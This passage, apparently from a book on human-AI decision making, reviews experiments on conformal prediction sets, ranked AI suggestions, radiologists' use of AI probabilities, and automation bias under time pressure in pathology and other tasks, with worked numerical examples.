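0.04, 0.08, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.45, 0.58, 0.70, 0.88

The designer wants sets that leave out the right answer no more than 20% of the time. With n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, counting from the smallest. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-smallest score is 0.70. For each new photograph, the software shows every condition with a score of 0.70 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.30.

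| Photograph | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Eczema |
| Unclear | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Eczema, psoriasis |

The method works because of how the scores rank. If the new photograph comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the old scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-smallest old score, in which case the set includes the right answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities aren't calibrated. A poor model can still reach 80%, but with longer sets.

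The simple version of the method can also produce an empty set. If four conditions had probabilities of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, none would reach the 0.30 cutoff, and the doctor would get a blank list when the software's predictions were least certain.

### An average over many cases

The 80% is an average over many photographs, not the chance that the set now on the screen contains the right answer. If the skin software's probabilities are calibrated, that chance is 92% for the clear photograph and 75% for the unclear one. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that some researchers, even in published work, mistake the average for a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

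The average accuracy of prediction sets can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose 80% of a clinic's photographs show common conditions, and the sets for these contain the right answer 90% of the time. The other 20% show rare conditions, and their sets contain it only 40% of the time. The overall rate is 80%, but a doctor who relies on that figure will trust the sets far too much when the condition is rare.

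Nine calibration cases are also too few for real use. The long-run rate can fall well above or below 80% depending on which nine the designer draws, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation would be about 1.3 points.

Adding calibration cases does not help if the new photographs are of a different kind from those used for calibration. If the clinic buys a new camera or starts treating children, a new score may no longer be equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores, in which case the guarantee no longer holds. The screen may not change when this happens, so the operator may still read "80%" after it has stopped being true.

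### Prediction sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether a varying length helps people choose. They recruited 450 people online and gave each person one of three tasks:

- recognising which of 20 everyday objects appeared in a photograph taken from an awkward angle
- deciding which of 10 emotions a Reddit comment expressed
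- deciding which of 20 categories, such as athlete or political party, a name in a Wikipedia sentence belonged to

Each photograph stayed on the screen for only 0.22 seconds, but people could take as long as they liked to answer. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw a list of the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a prediction set. Cresswell and colleagues set the error rate of the prediction sets to match that of the lists, so that the right answer appeared about equally often in both, and told participants the rate.

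People with sets were significantly more accurate than people with lists on all three tasks. On the emotions task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists. Speed didn't consistently improve: sets made people significantly faster at categorising names, but people with no help were the fastest on the emotions task.

The length of the prediction sets explains much of the gain in accuracy. The sets averaged 1.7 candidates for objects, 2.5 for emotions and 1.8 for names, and they helped most when they contained a single candidate. When Cresswell and colleagues gave another 50 people longer sets for the emotions task, averaging 2.8 candidates, accuracy fell to 56.9%. They also compared two models on the object task, one that was right 61% of the time alone and one that was right 83% of the time. The better model helped people with sets much more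 than people with lists, because it shortened the sets while the lists stayed at three candidates.

But the lists in this experiment weren't ranked. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the order of the candidates and their probabilities from all participants, which puts a list of three at a greater disadvantage than a prediction set. When the model assigns nearly all the probability to one candidate, a set of one shows only that candidate, while an unordered list of three doesn't show which candidate is most likely. A ranked list would have put it at the top. So the experiment is good evidence for varying the length when people can't see which candidate the model rates highest, but it doesn't compare prediction sets with ranked lists.

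The experiment is also less encouraging about oversight than the gains in accuracy suggest. On both text tasks, the model's first choice was right more often (67.2% of the time for emotions) than people were with any of the displays. People chose answers from outside the set about as often as the set was wrong, but this shows well-judged trust only if the sets they rejected were the wrong ones. If 8% of sets are wrong and people reject 8% at random, they reject on average fewer than one of the eight wrong sets in every hundred. Participants also learned the right answer after every trial, and few operators get such quick feedback.

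### Unequal help

An average can hide differences that disadvantage particular groups. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports three more tasks with 600 people. In one, participants had to identify the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second. Ordinary prediction sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of people in the youngest age group, but by only 8% for those in the oldest.

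Calibrating each age group separately, so that its sets contain the right answer as often as everyone else's, widened the gap. The odds of a right answer rose by 37% for the youngest group and fell by 9% for the oldest. The model was less accurate on photographs of older people, so it needed longer sets to reach the same rate, and longer sets are less useful. The estimates for the oldest group are too imprecise to show that the sets did harm, but separate calibration widened the gap between groups in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups sets of similar length instead.

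### Ranked lists and sets on damaged photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) used ranked displays in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. About 600 people each labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. A quarter of the participants had no help, a quarter saw the model's top answer with its probability, and a quarter saw a ranked list of ten answers with probabilities. The rest saw a prediction set, sorted from most to least likely but without probabilities. Everyone could also search all the labels.

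Twelve of the photographs shown to each person had artificial blur, snow or frost, unlike those used to calibrate the prediction sets. The table gives the results for the hard photographs among them, which Zhang and colleagues grouped by the length of the prediction set. The shorter sets averaged 30 labels and the longer ones 91.

| Display | Shorter sets: right label on display | Shorter sets: people correct | Longer sets: right label on display | Longer sets: people correct |
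|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Ranked list of ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

On the photographs with shorter sets, the model's top answer was always wrong. People who saw only that answer chose the right label 16.9% of the time, compared with 23.6% for people with no help. The wrong suggestion seems to have lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, although the ranges of uncertainty around the two figures overlap slightly. People who saw the list of ten or the prediction set did better than people with no help because the list and the set often contained the right label further down.

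On the photographs with longer sets, people were most accurate with no help or a prediction set, and least accurate with the ranked list. The list contained the right label only 20% of the time, and people shown it were right 22 percentage points less often than people with no help. Each half of the table covers only ten photographs, so the exact figures could easily change with a different selection, but a drop this large is a serious reason for concern about lists that stop too early.

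One possible reason is that people search less once they have a list. On the four undamaged photographs, 95% of those with a list of ten labels took every answer from it, as did 90% of those with a prediction set. Only 39% of those who saw a single answer always accepted it. Choosing from the list was often sensible, since a list is more likely than a single answer to contain the right label. But people can assume that the right label must be among ten plausible ones, whereas they look elsewhere when a single answer is obviously wrong.

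On the easy damaged photographs, all three displays always contained the right label, but people were right 89.6% of the time with the top answer, 85.7% with the list of ten and 79.5% with the prediction set. Over all the photographs, the prediction set did best, with accuracy of 66%, compared with 64% for the list, 63% for the top answer and 41% with no help. The best display therefore depends on how often the model performs badly, and an operator may not know when that is happening.

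### Overlooking an answer that is on the list

When people made mistakes on the undamaged photographs, the right label was usually in front of them. It was in the set for 60% of the mistakes made with a prediction set, and in the list for 80% of the mistakes made with a list of ten. The higher share doesn't prove that a list of ten is harder to use. If a display always contained the right label, the share would be 100%, however rare mistakes were.

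The problem is clearer with the hard, damaged photographs, where the shorter sets contained the right label 90% of the time but people were right only 45.1% of the time. Even if every correct answer came from the set, people found the right label in only half of the sets that contained it. With the list of ten, they found it in at most about 60% of the lists that contained it.

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two simulated users who help interpret these figures: an expert, who recognises the right label whenever the set contains it, and a guesser, who picks a label from the set at random. With a set of 30 labels that contains the right one 90% of the time, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 3%. With a list of ten that contains it 60% of the time, they would be right 60% and 6% of the time. An expert therefore gains from a longer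 list, while a guesser does better with a short one even if it omits the right label more often. Zhang and colleagues' participants were somewhere between the expert and the guesser.

Designers could shorten long sets by grouping the candidates, for example by showing "dog" in place of twelve breeds. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) reports a small test in which the researchers themselves chose between grouped and ordinary sets. They preferred the grouped sets in 52% of judgements on one dataset and 58% on another, but generally found very broad labels such as "object" unhelpful. They didn't measure accuracy, and preferences are a poor substitute for it. When Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they would pay to use their display again, the averages ranged only from $1.70 to $1.84, even though the displays had very different effects on accuracy for hard photographs.

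### What a test of list order would need to measure

The order of the suggestions probably matters. Among the 26 people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment who said they trusted the predictions in their sets, half reported concentrating on the top suggestions. But that experiment put the most likely labels first in both the lists and the sets, and Cresswell and colleagues hid the order in both, so neither experiment isolates the effect of order.

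To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers could give two groups the same candidates, sorted for one group and shuffled for the other. They would also need to report results separately for cases where the model's first choice is wrong. Suppose the first choice is right 80% of the time, and the right answer is lower on the list another 15% of the time. In this example, people given a shuffled list find the right answer 70% of the time when the list contains it. Sorting raises this to 85% when the first choice is right, but lowers it to 45% when the right answer is further down.

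In this invented example, sorting raises overall accuracy from 66.5% to 74.8% but makes people much worse at correcting the model. Reporting only the overall figure would hide that effect. If the list still contained the right answer 95% of the time but the first choice was right less than about 59% of the time, sorting would lower overall accuracy too. A ranking that usually helps could therefore do harm in unusual conditions, when the operator's judgement is most valuable.

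### How a doctor should use a set

A doctor who has a calibrated probability for each condition, and knows nothing that the software doesn't, can choose an action by weighing the possible outcomes, as Vista did for engine faults. A prediction set doesn't allow this calculation because it doesn't show how likely each condition in it is. Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a set is therefore not fully defined, and they describe several strategies people might follow.

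The unclear photograph shows how much the choice of strategy can matter. Its prediction set contains eczema and psoriasis, with a stated success rate of 80%. Suppose the doctor must either treat the patient at once or refer them to a cancer specialist. Failing to refer a patient with melanoma does 20 points of harm, and an unnecessary referral does 1.

| How the doctor reads the set | Chance of melanoma | Decision |
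|---|---|---|
| Divides the probability equally among the conditions listed | 0% | Treat |
| Prepares for the worst outcome among the conditions listed | Not considered | Treat |
| Gives 80% to the conditions listed and 20% to the one left out | 20% | Refer |

Each of these readings is defensible. Hullman and colleagues describe a recent proof that preparing for the worst listed outcome is the best policy for a cautious person who knows only the set and its success rate. Here, however, that policy leads the doctor to treat a patient who has a 25% chance of melanoma according to the software. If that probability is calibrated, treating at once has an expected harm of 5 points, compared with 0.75 for referring the patient.

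The set left out melanoma because it was the least likely condition, even though it was by far the most dangerous. Conformal prediction treats every missing answer as equally bad. Vista's first prototype avoided this problem by ranking faults by expected harm as well as by probability. A designer could also choose a lower error rate. At 10%, the cut-off becomes the ninth-smallest score, 0.88, so the set includes every condition with a probability of at least 0.12. The set for the unclear photograph then includes melanoma, while the set for the clear one still contains only one condition. In software that covers hundreds of conditions, the same change might add a long list of harmless rashes.

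Some researchers design prediction sets around the person's performance instead of a stated success rate. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes one such method, which led people to more accurate answers than standard conformal sets did. Another approach forbids people to choose anything outside the set. Straitouri and Rodriguez found in 2023 that this can make people more accurate. But it also prevents them from correcting a set that leaves out the right answer, and making such corrections is a large part of an overseer's job.

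Probabilities can also be hard to use when the doctor has information that the software lacks, such as the patient's history. The doctor then has to combine even a perfectly calibrated 25% with the other evidence.

### Giving radiologists the AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in July 2023 and since revised) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists examined past chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probability for each possible abnormality, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The radiologists gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or further tests. They had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient.

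Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five chest specialists. By that standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own probabilities moved 18% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average distance from the specialists' opinion by 4%.

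Radiologists did no better on average because the AI's probabilities helped in some cases and hurt in others. They did better when the AI gave an abnormality a probability close to zero, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the probability also improved the judgements of radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but worsened the judgements of those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. More evidence would not make someone who combined it correctly do worse on average.

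### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how radiologists combine the two sources. It uses odds, which are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent. The weights b and d are both 1 for someone who combines the evidence perfectly, provided the ratio also accounts for what that person has already seen.

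In the version that fitted the radiologists best, they gave the AI's evidence a weight (b) of 0.26, much less than the 0.88 (d) they gave their own. Agarwal and colleagues call giving the AI too little weight *automation neglect*. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and raises the probability to 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based only on the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 30%, because the AI's estimate adds no new information. A radiologist who treats that estimate as independent evidence and gives it full weight would go up to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would end up at about 40%.

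In this example, distrust of the AI partly protects the radiologist from double counting. Training that only encouraged radiologists to trust the AI more would make the double counting worse. They would also need to learn when the AI had probably detected something they had missed. The Patriot crew risked the same double counting when they queried the Tornado's transponder.

The experiment compared showing radiologists the AI's probabilities with giving them no AI help. It didn't test ranked lists or prediction sets, so it can't show that radiologists would do better with another display. Double counting could occur with any of these displays, since a doctor who sees a condition on a list may treat it as new evidence for a suspicion they formed from the same image. The AI also dates from 2019, and a current system's errors may compare differently with radiologists' errors.

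### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues calculate from these results that the AI should decide some cases alone and that radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its probabilities. For cloudy areas in the lungs, one common type of finding, radiologists would take part in about half of the cases even if a missed diagnosis were extremely harmful. They would see the AI's probabilities in only a minority of those.

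This arrangement uses the strengths of each, because the AI was most accurate when its probability was close to zero and the radiologists did better when it was in the middle. But nobody would check the cases in which the AI was confident. If a new scanner or a new group of patients made its confident answers less reliable, the system would still leave those cases to the AI alone. A hospital could reduce this risk by having radiologists read a random sample of them, though this would take some of their time. Radiologists who know that they receive only difficult cases may also judge them differently, a question that Agarwal and colleagues leave for later work.

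### Which radiologists benefit

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists to see who gained from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues had focused on two broad types of abnormality, while Martin included 15 diagnostic judgements and scored each as right or wrong. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, or about one extra correct judgement in 190.

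Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, as did those whose confidence was better calibrated. Martin measured calibration as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and accuracy without the AI. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 percentage points less. Among those with similar accuracy, radiologists whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more.

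It makes sense that people who know how often they are wrong would be better at deciding when to take advice. But these are correlations, so they don't prove that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI. The calibration result was also weaker, and not statistically significant, when Martin measured calibration in some other ways.

Differences between radiologists also appear outside experiments. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines the use of AI in clinical work to detect pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Some radiologists disagreed with the AI much more often than others, and these differences persisted after years of use.

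## Pathologists against the clock: time pressure and acceptance of AI advice

The radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities had no time limit. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, had ten seconds per image. With a countdown running, the 28 pathologists relied more on an AI's advice but did not accept wrong advice more often. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyse the same experiment further, so agreement among the three papers isn't independent confirmation.

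### Twenty images, two weeks apart

The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a sample with too little tumour DNA can give a false negative. Direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25%. Counting every cell would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists usually estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

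Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years' experience. They first made estimates for 20 images without help. Two weeks later they made estimates for the same images with advice from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest. The screen showed the AI's percentage estimate and an example of each kind of cell, and participants could switch on coloured dots marking every cell the AI had detected.

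In each round, ten of the images had a countdown. Rosbach and colleagues calculated that entering an estimate takes at least seven seconds, and pilot participants found a seven-second limit too short. They settled on ten seconds, the fastest pilot participant's average time. The image blurred after three-quarters of that time, but participants could still enter an answer late. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

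| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The countdown increased the experts' error by 1.7 points when they worked without AI and by 0.5 points when they worked with it. The AI may therefore have protected them from some of the effects of haste, but the difference between the two increases was far from significant (p = 0.46). Even the 1.7-point increase was significant only on a one-sided test, which can detect an increase in error but not a decrease.

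The overall improvement with AI was statistically significant. However, the round with AI always came second, and no group repeated the task without it, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

### Moving towards the AI's figure

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far an expert's estimate moved between the two rounds:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

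An expert who first said 22%, then saw the AI's figure of 40% and said 31%, would score 9/(9 + 9), or 0.5. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase.

A score near 0.5 isn't evidence of blind trust, because the best guess is halfway between two estimates when they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated. Some extra reliance under pressure may also be sensible, since haste makes the expert's estimate less accurate but doesn't affect the AI's. Suppose the AI's typical error equals that of an unhurried expert without AI, and the errors are unrelated. The average errors in the table then give a best weight for the AI's estimate of 0.50 without a countdown and 0.56 with one, an increase about as large as the one in the experiment.

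The score also ignores direction. An expert who moved from 22% to 13%, away from the AI's 40%, would still score 0.25, so more erratic answers under pressure could raise the average even if trust did not increase. In a second analysis that accounted for direction, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, while the weight on the expert's first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the idea that reliance increased, but the countdown apparently applied to the same images in both rounds. A hurried first estimate is a worse predictor of what an expert will think two weeks later, so it could lose weight even if the AI's influence stayed the same.

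Participants who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, perhaps because they found its figure reassuring.

### How often wrong advice won, and how badly

To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the 25% minimum, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's final estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, and half of those 38 were made under the countdown.

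That 7% understates how readily the experts accepted wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The best measure of oversight would divide the 38 cases by the number of times an expert who had been right saw wrong advice, but Rosbach and colleagues don't report that number. But some of the 38 may have had little to do with the AI, since a person who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 26% two weeks later.

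In another 29 cases, right advice led an expert to correct a first estimate that was on the wrong side of 25%. Judged by this 25% minimum, the advice made more right answers wrong than it corrected. The average error still fell, which is possible because an estimate can improve greatly, say from 70% to a correct 55%, without crossing 25%.

Wrong advice seemed to lead to larger errors under the countdown. The average error was 19.4 percentage points in the 19 cases without the countdown and 27.8 in the 19 cases with it. But errors varied so much within each group that the difference of 8.4 points is only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The AI may also have been further off on the images in one group than in the other. If the estimate is used only to decide whether a sample is fit for sequencing, being on the wrong side of the 25% threshold does the same harm whether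 the error is 19 points or 28.

### When the AI makes the same mistake

An AI can also do harm by agreeing with someone who is already wrong. Rosbach and colleagues examined cases in which the expert's first estimate was more than five points out. When the AI's figure was close to that estimate and wrong in the same direction, it had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, versus 0.43 when the two figures were far apart. The experts were also more confident when the AI agreed with their mistake (3.87 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale).

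The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen this confirmation bias, but they report that the pressure weakened it. They related the gap between the AI's figure and the pathologist's first estimate to the gap that remained between the AI's figure and the final answer. The slope of that relationship fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it.

The fall in the slope may be the increase in reliance measured another way. An expert who always moved 35% of the way towards the AI's figure, however near or far it was, would leave 65% of the gap and produce a slope of 0.65. One who always moved 44% would produce a slope of 0.56. Neither expert favours advice that agrees with them, so the fall doesn't show that confirmation bias weakened. The comparison of weights for near and far advice could have tested this, but Rosbach and colleagues didn't repeat it separately for hurried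 and unhurried estimates.

### A countdown and a caseload

Rosbach and colleagues caution that pathologists' deadlines usually come from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each one. A pathologist with ten images and 100 seconds could spend 5 seconds on each of eight easy images and 30 on each of two hard ones. A ten-second countdown for each image prevents that, so it may exaggerate the harm that time pressure does on hard images. But the experiment leaves out the tiredness that builds up over a long day, and its participants knew that no patient depended on their answers.

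Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, people caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had less time, whereas a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey found that people relied less on automation under time pressure. *Offloading Score* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust". Programmers in that study had either one hour or four to build a web application, which is closer to a real deadline than a ten-second timer. But the study assumed that the shorter limit would increase reliance and used that assumption to check a new measure, so it can't also serve as evidence for the effect.

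### Seeing the advice before or after answering

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) compared ways of presenting AI advice to people under time pressure. Members of the public prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. Each puzzle had a best medicine worth one point, a second-best worth half a point, and several wrong ones. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%.

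One group had no AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation together with the puzzle. A third saw them only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A fourth got a random mixture of these arrangements. Participants under time pressure saw a timer that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle, with 20 seconds for reconsidering if the advice came after a first answer, but they could take longer.

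In the first experiment, 159 people worked with and without timers in alternating five-minute blocks. After a block with timers, they kept working fast without them. In the second experiment, 316 people therefore worked either with or without timers for the whole 20-minute session. In the table, overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people gave as their final answer.

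| | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no AI | 66% | 86 | – |
| No timer, advice with puzzle | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, advice after first answer | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, no AI | 51% | 44 | – |
| Timer, advice with puzzle | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, advice after first answer | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without timers, results were similar whether people saw the advice at once or answered before seeing it. With timers, people who saw the advice at once were significantly faster than those who answered first, but followed significantly more bad advice. Their scores were about the same.

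The scores follow the same pattern as the pathologists' errors. Timers lowered the score by 15 points without AI but by only 3 when people saw advice with the puzzle, even though overreliance in that group rose from 41% to 59%. The rise had little effect on the score because the extra 18% of poor recommendations that people accepted made up only about 7% of all puzzles, and half of those recommendations still earned half a point. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would see that time pressure affected its staff less when they used AI, but could miss that they had become worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

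### People who follow the AI most

Some people consistently followed bad advice more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more reliant and a less reliant half. The half a person fell into during the first ten minutes predicted the half they fell into during the last ten. The less reliant people scored higher with AI than either unaided people or the AI alone. Under time pressure, the more reliant half scored higher than unaided people but no higher than the AI alone.

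The best time to show advice also differed between the more reliant and less reliant halves of the participants. Among those under time pressure who got a random mix of arrangements, the more reliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came with the puzzle and 70% when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. The less reliant half did equally well on hard puzzles either way, and were faster when they saw the advice immediately.

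These comparisons were exploratory, and each half probably contained only about two dozen people. Overreliance may also partly reflect skill. Anyone who solves a puzzle correctly will reject a wrong recommendation, so some "overreliers" may have found the puzzles difficult. Scores on personality questionnaires correlated only weakly with overreliance, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

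### Losing money and running out of time

Urgent decisions are often important too, so the effects of haste are easy to confuse with those of high stakes. Haduong and Smith separated the two in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024, revised 2025). They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people working alone get right only about 55% of the time. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then change their own. The AI judged half of the reviews correctly.

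Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The ordinary rule paid a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer. The high-stakes rule also deducted $0.80 for each wrong answer. Under the time-limit rule, people earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

With money to lose, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. They averaged about 30 seconds under the other two rules, so the time limit required little change from a typical participant, but under it they took only about 20 seconds and were slightly less accurate. Swaroop and colleagues' participants also used less time than their timers suggested, so a deadline can reduce thinking time by more than it requires.

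In Haduong and Smith's study, the time limit made people who saw an explanation written by ChatGPT worse at keeping a right answer when the AI was wrong, and also worse at correcting a wrong answer when the AI was right. Together, these changes suggest that hurried people became worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith instead attribute the poorer results under the time limit to heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant did report that they "just went with it" in the timed cases, but heavier reliance would explain only the first change.

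The more recent *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that when money depended on their answers, people declined to answer more often, with or without AI advice, and asked for advice less often. In a study of 853 people who received advice without asking, financial stakes improved correctness only when advice was present. Stakes seem to make people more careful, but care helps only if they have something useful to examine.

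### A model of hurried decisions

One possible mechanism, which none of the experiments above tested, would explain much of this pattern. Psychologists often model a quick choice between two answers as a running total of evidence that starts somewhere between two boundaries, one for each answer. Evidence pushes the total towards the right answer on average, random noise pushes it both ways, and the person answers when it reaches a boundary. Advice could move the starting point towards the recommended answer, and time pressure could bring the boundaries closer together, so that the person decides on less evidence.

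Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the probability of reaching the wrong boundary:

error rate = (e^(−2k) − e^(−2m)) / (e^(2m) − e^(−2m))

where m = az/σ² and k = ax/σ². Here a is the drift, the average speed at which evidence moves the total towards the right answer, and σ is the amount of noise. The distance from the midpoint to either boundary is z. The starting point is x, measured from the midpoint, and it is negative when it lies nearer the wrong answer.

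Let the drift and the noise both be 1. With boundaries 2 apart and no advice, m is 1, k is 0 and the error rate is 12%. If wrong advice moves the start from the midpoint to 30% of the way from the wrong boundary to the correct one, k is −0.4 and the error rate is 29%. The table also shows results for boundaries 1 apart, and for correct advice that moves the start equally far in the other direction.

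| Distance between boundaries | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (unhurried) | 12% | 4% | 29% |
| 1 (hurried) | 27% | 13% | 48% |

In the model, haste adds 15 percentage points to the error rate without advice, 9 with correct advice and 19 with wrong advice. If the AI is right 70% of the time, haste adds about 12 points on average, less than it does without AI. This matches the pathologists' result, in which AI reduced the effect of haste overall but wrong advice became more damaging. By the same paper's formula for decision time, moving the boundaries closer together cuts the average time without advice by about 70%.

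The model can also explain why Haduong and Smith's participants gained so little from being careful. High stakes would move the boundaries apart, but people who are right only 55% of the time collect very little useful evidence. The formulas imply that 40% more thinking time would raise their accuracy only to about 56%.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, fitted a related model to people who agreed or disagreed with advice about broken bones in X-rays. People took longer over advice labelled as coming from an AI than over advice labelled as human. The model attributed this to a higher boundary for AI advice, with no difference in starting preference. That shows that the source of advice can affect caution, but every trial included advice, so the experiment couldn't test whether receiving advice moves the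 starting point.

Advice might instead reduce the drift, if people who have seen an answer examine the evidence less closely. The difference matters for choosing a remedy, because extra time lets the evidence overcome a shifted starting point but may not make up for a lower drift. Someone can look at the image for longer and still learn little. Many of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulator had opened every reading that contradicted it, which fits a lower drift better.

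### What it costs to slow people down

Of the remedies, making people answer before they see the advice has the most clearly measured drawback. It added 14 seconds per puzzle, about a third more time, for Swaroop and colleagues' hurried participants. At these speeds, a person working for 20 minutes would complete about 29 puzzles with immediate advice, earning 21.7 points and losing 7.6. Someone who answered first would complete about 22, earning 16.6 points and losing 5.2. Answering first is therefore better only if a lost point does more than about twice as much harm as an earned point does good, assuming that an untreated alien comes to no harm. In an emergency room, where patients may get worse while they wait, the ratio would have to be higher.

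Slowing only some people on some cases would take less time than slowing everyone on every case. In the group with mixed arrangements, hurried people took 43 seconds when advice came with the puzzle and 66 when they had to answer first. If that 23-second difference applied equally to everyone, requiring an answer first only from the half who relied more on the advice, and only on hard puzzles, would add about 6 seconds to the average puzzle. It would also raise the average score by nearly 4 points. The software would need to identify which puzzles were hard and which people trusted the advice too much, though it could estimate people's trust from their first ten minutes.

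A designer can save more time by showing advice only when it contradicts the person's answer. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this with people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants who saw advice only when they disagreed with the AI followed it less than those who saw it from the start, but overall performance was not significantly different. When the AI was wrong, they had already given the right answer 74% of the time, and they kept it in 84% of those cases. They were therefore wrong in about 38% of the cases where the AI was wrong. The method can't correct errors that the person and the AI share, which made up about two-thirds of these mistakes. People who know how it works may also take the absence of advice as confirmation.

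Delaying the advice gives people time to form a view without making them record it. Haduong and Smith describe a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which a delay reduced the influence of the AI's answer. The designer sets the length of the delay in advance, but it slows every case, including those where the AI is right. A ten-second delay on 100 cases takes nearly 17 minutes. If the AI's confidence is well calibrated, the software could delay only the 20 least certain cases, which would take a little over three minutes and might cover most of the errors, though confident mistakes would still appear without a delay.

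Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to revise their answer usually reduced their reliance on the AI, probably because keeping an answer takes less effort than changing it. A time limit can therefore favour whichever answer a person already has, and the system's designer decides whether that is the AI's answer or the person's own.

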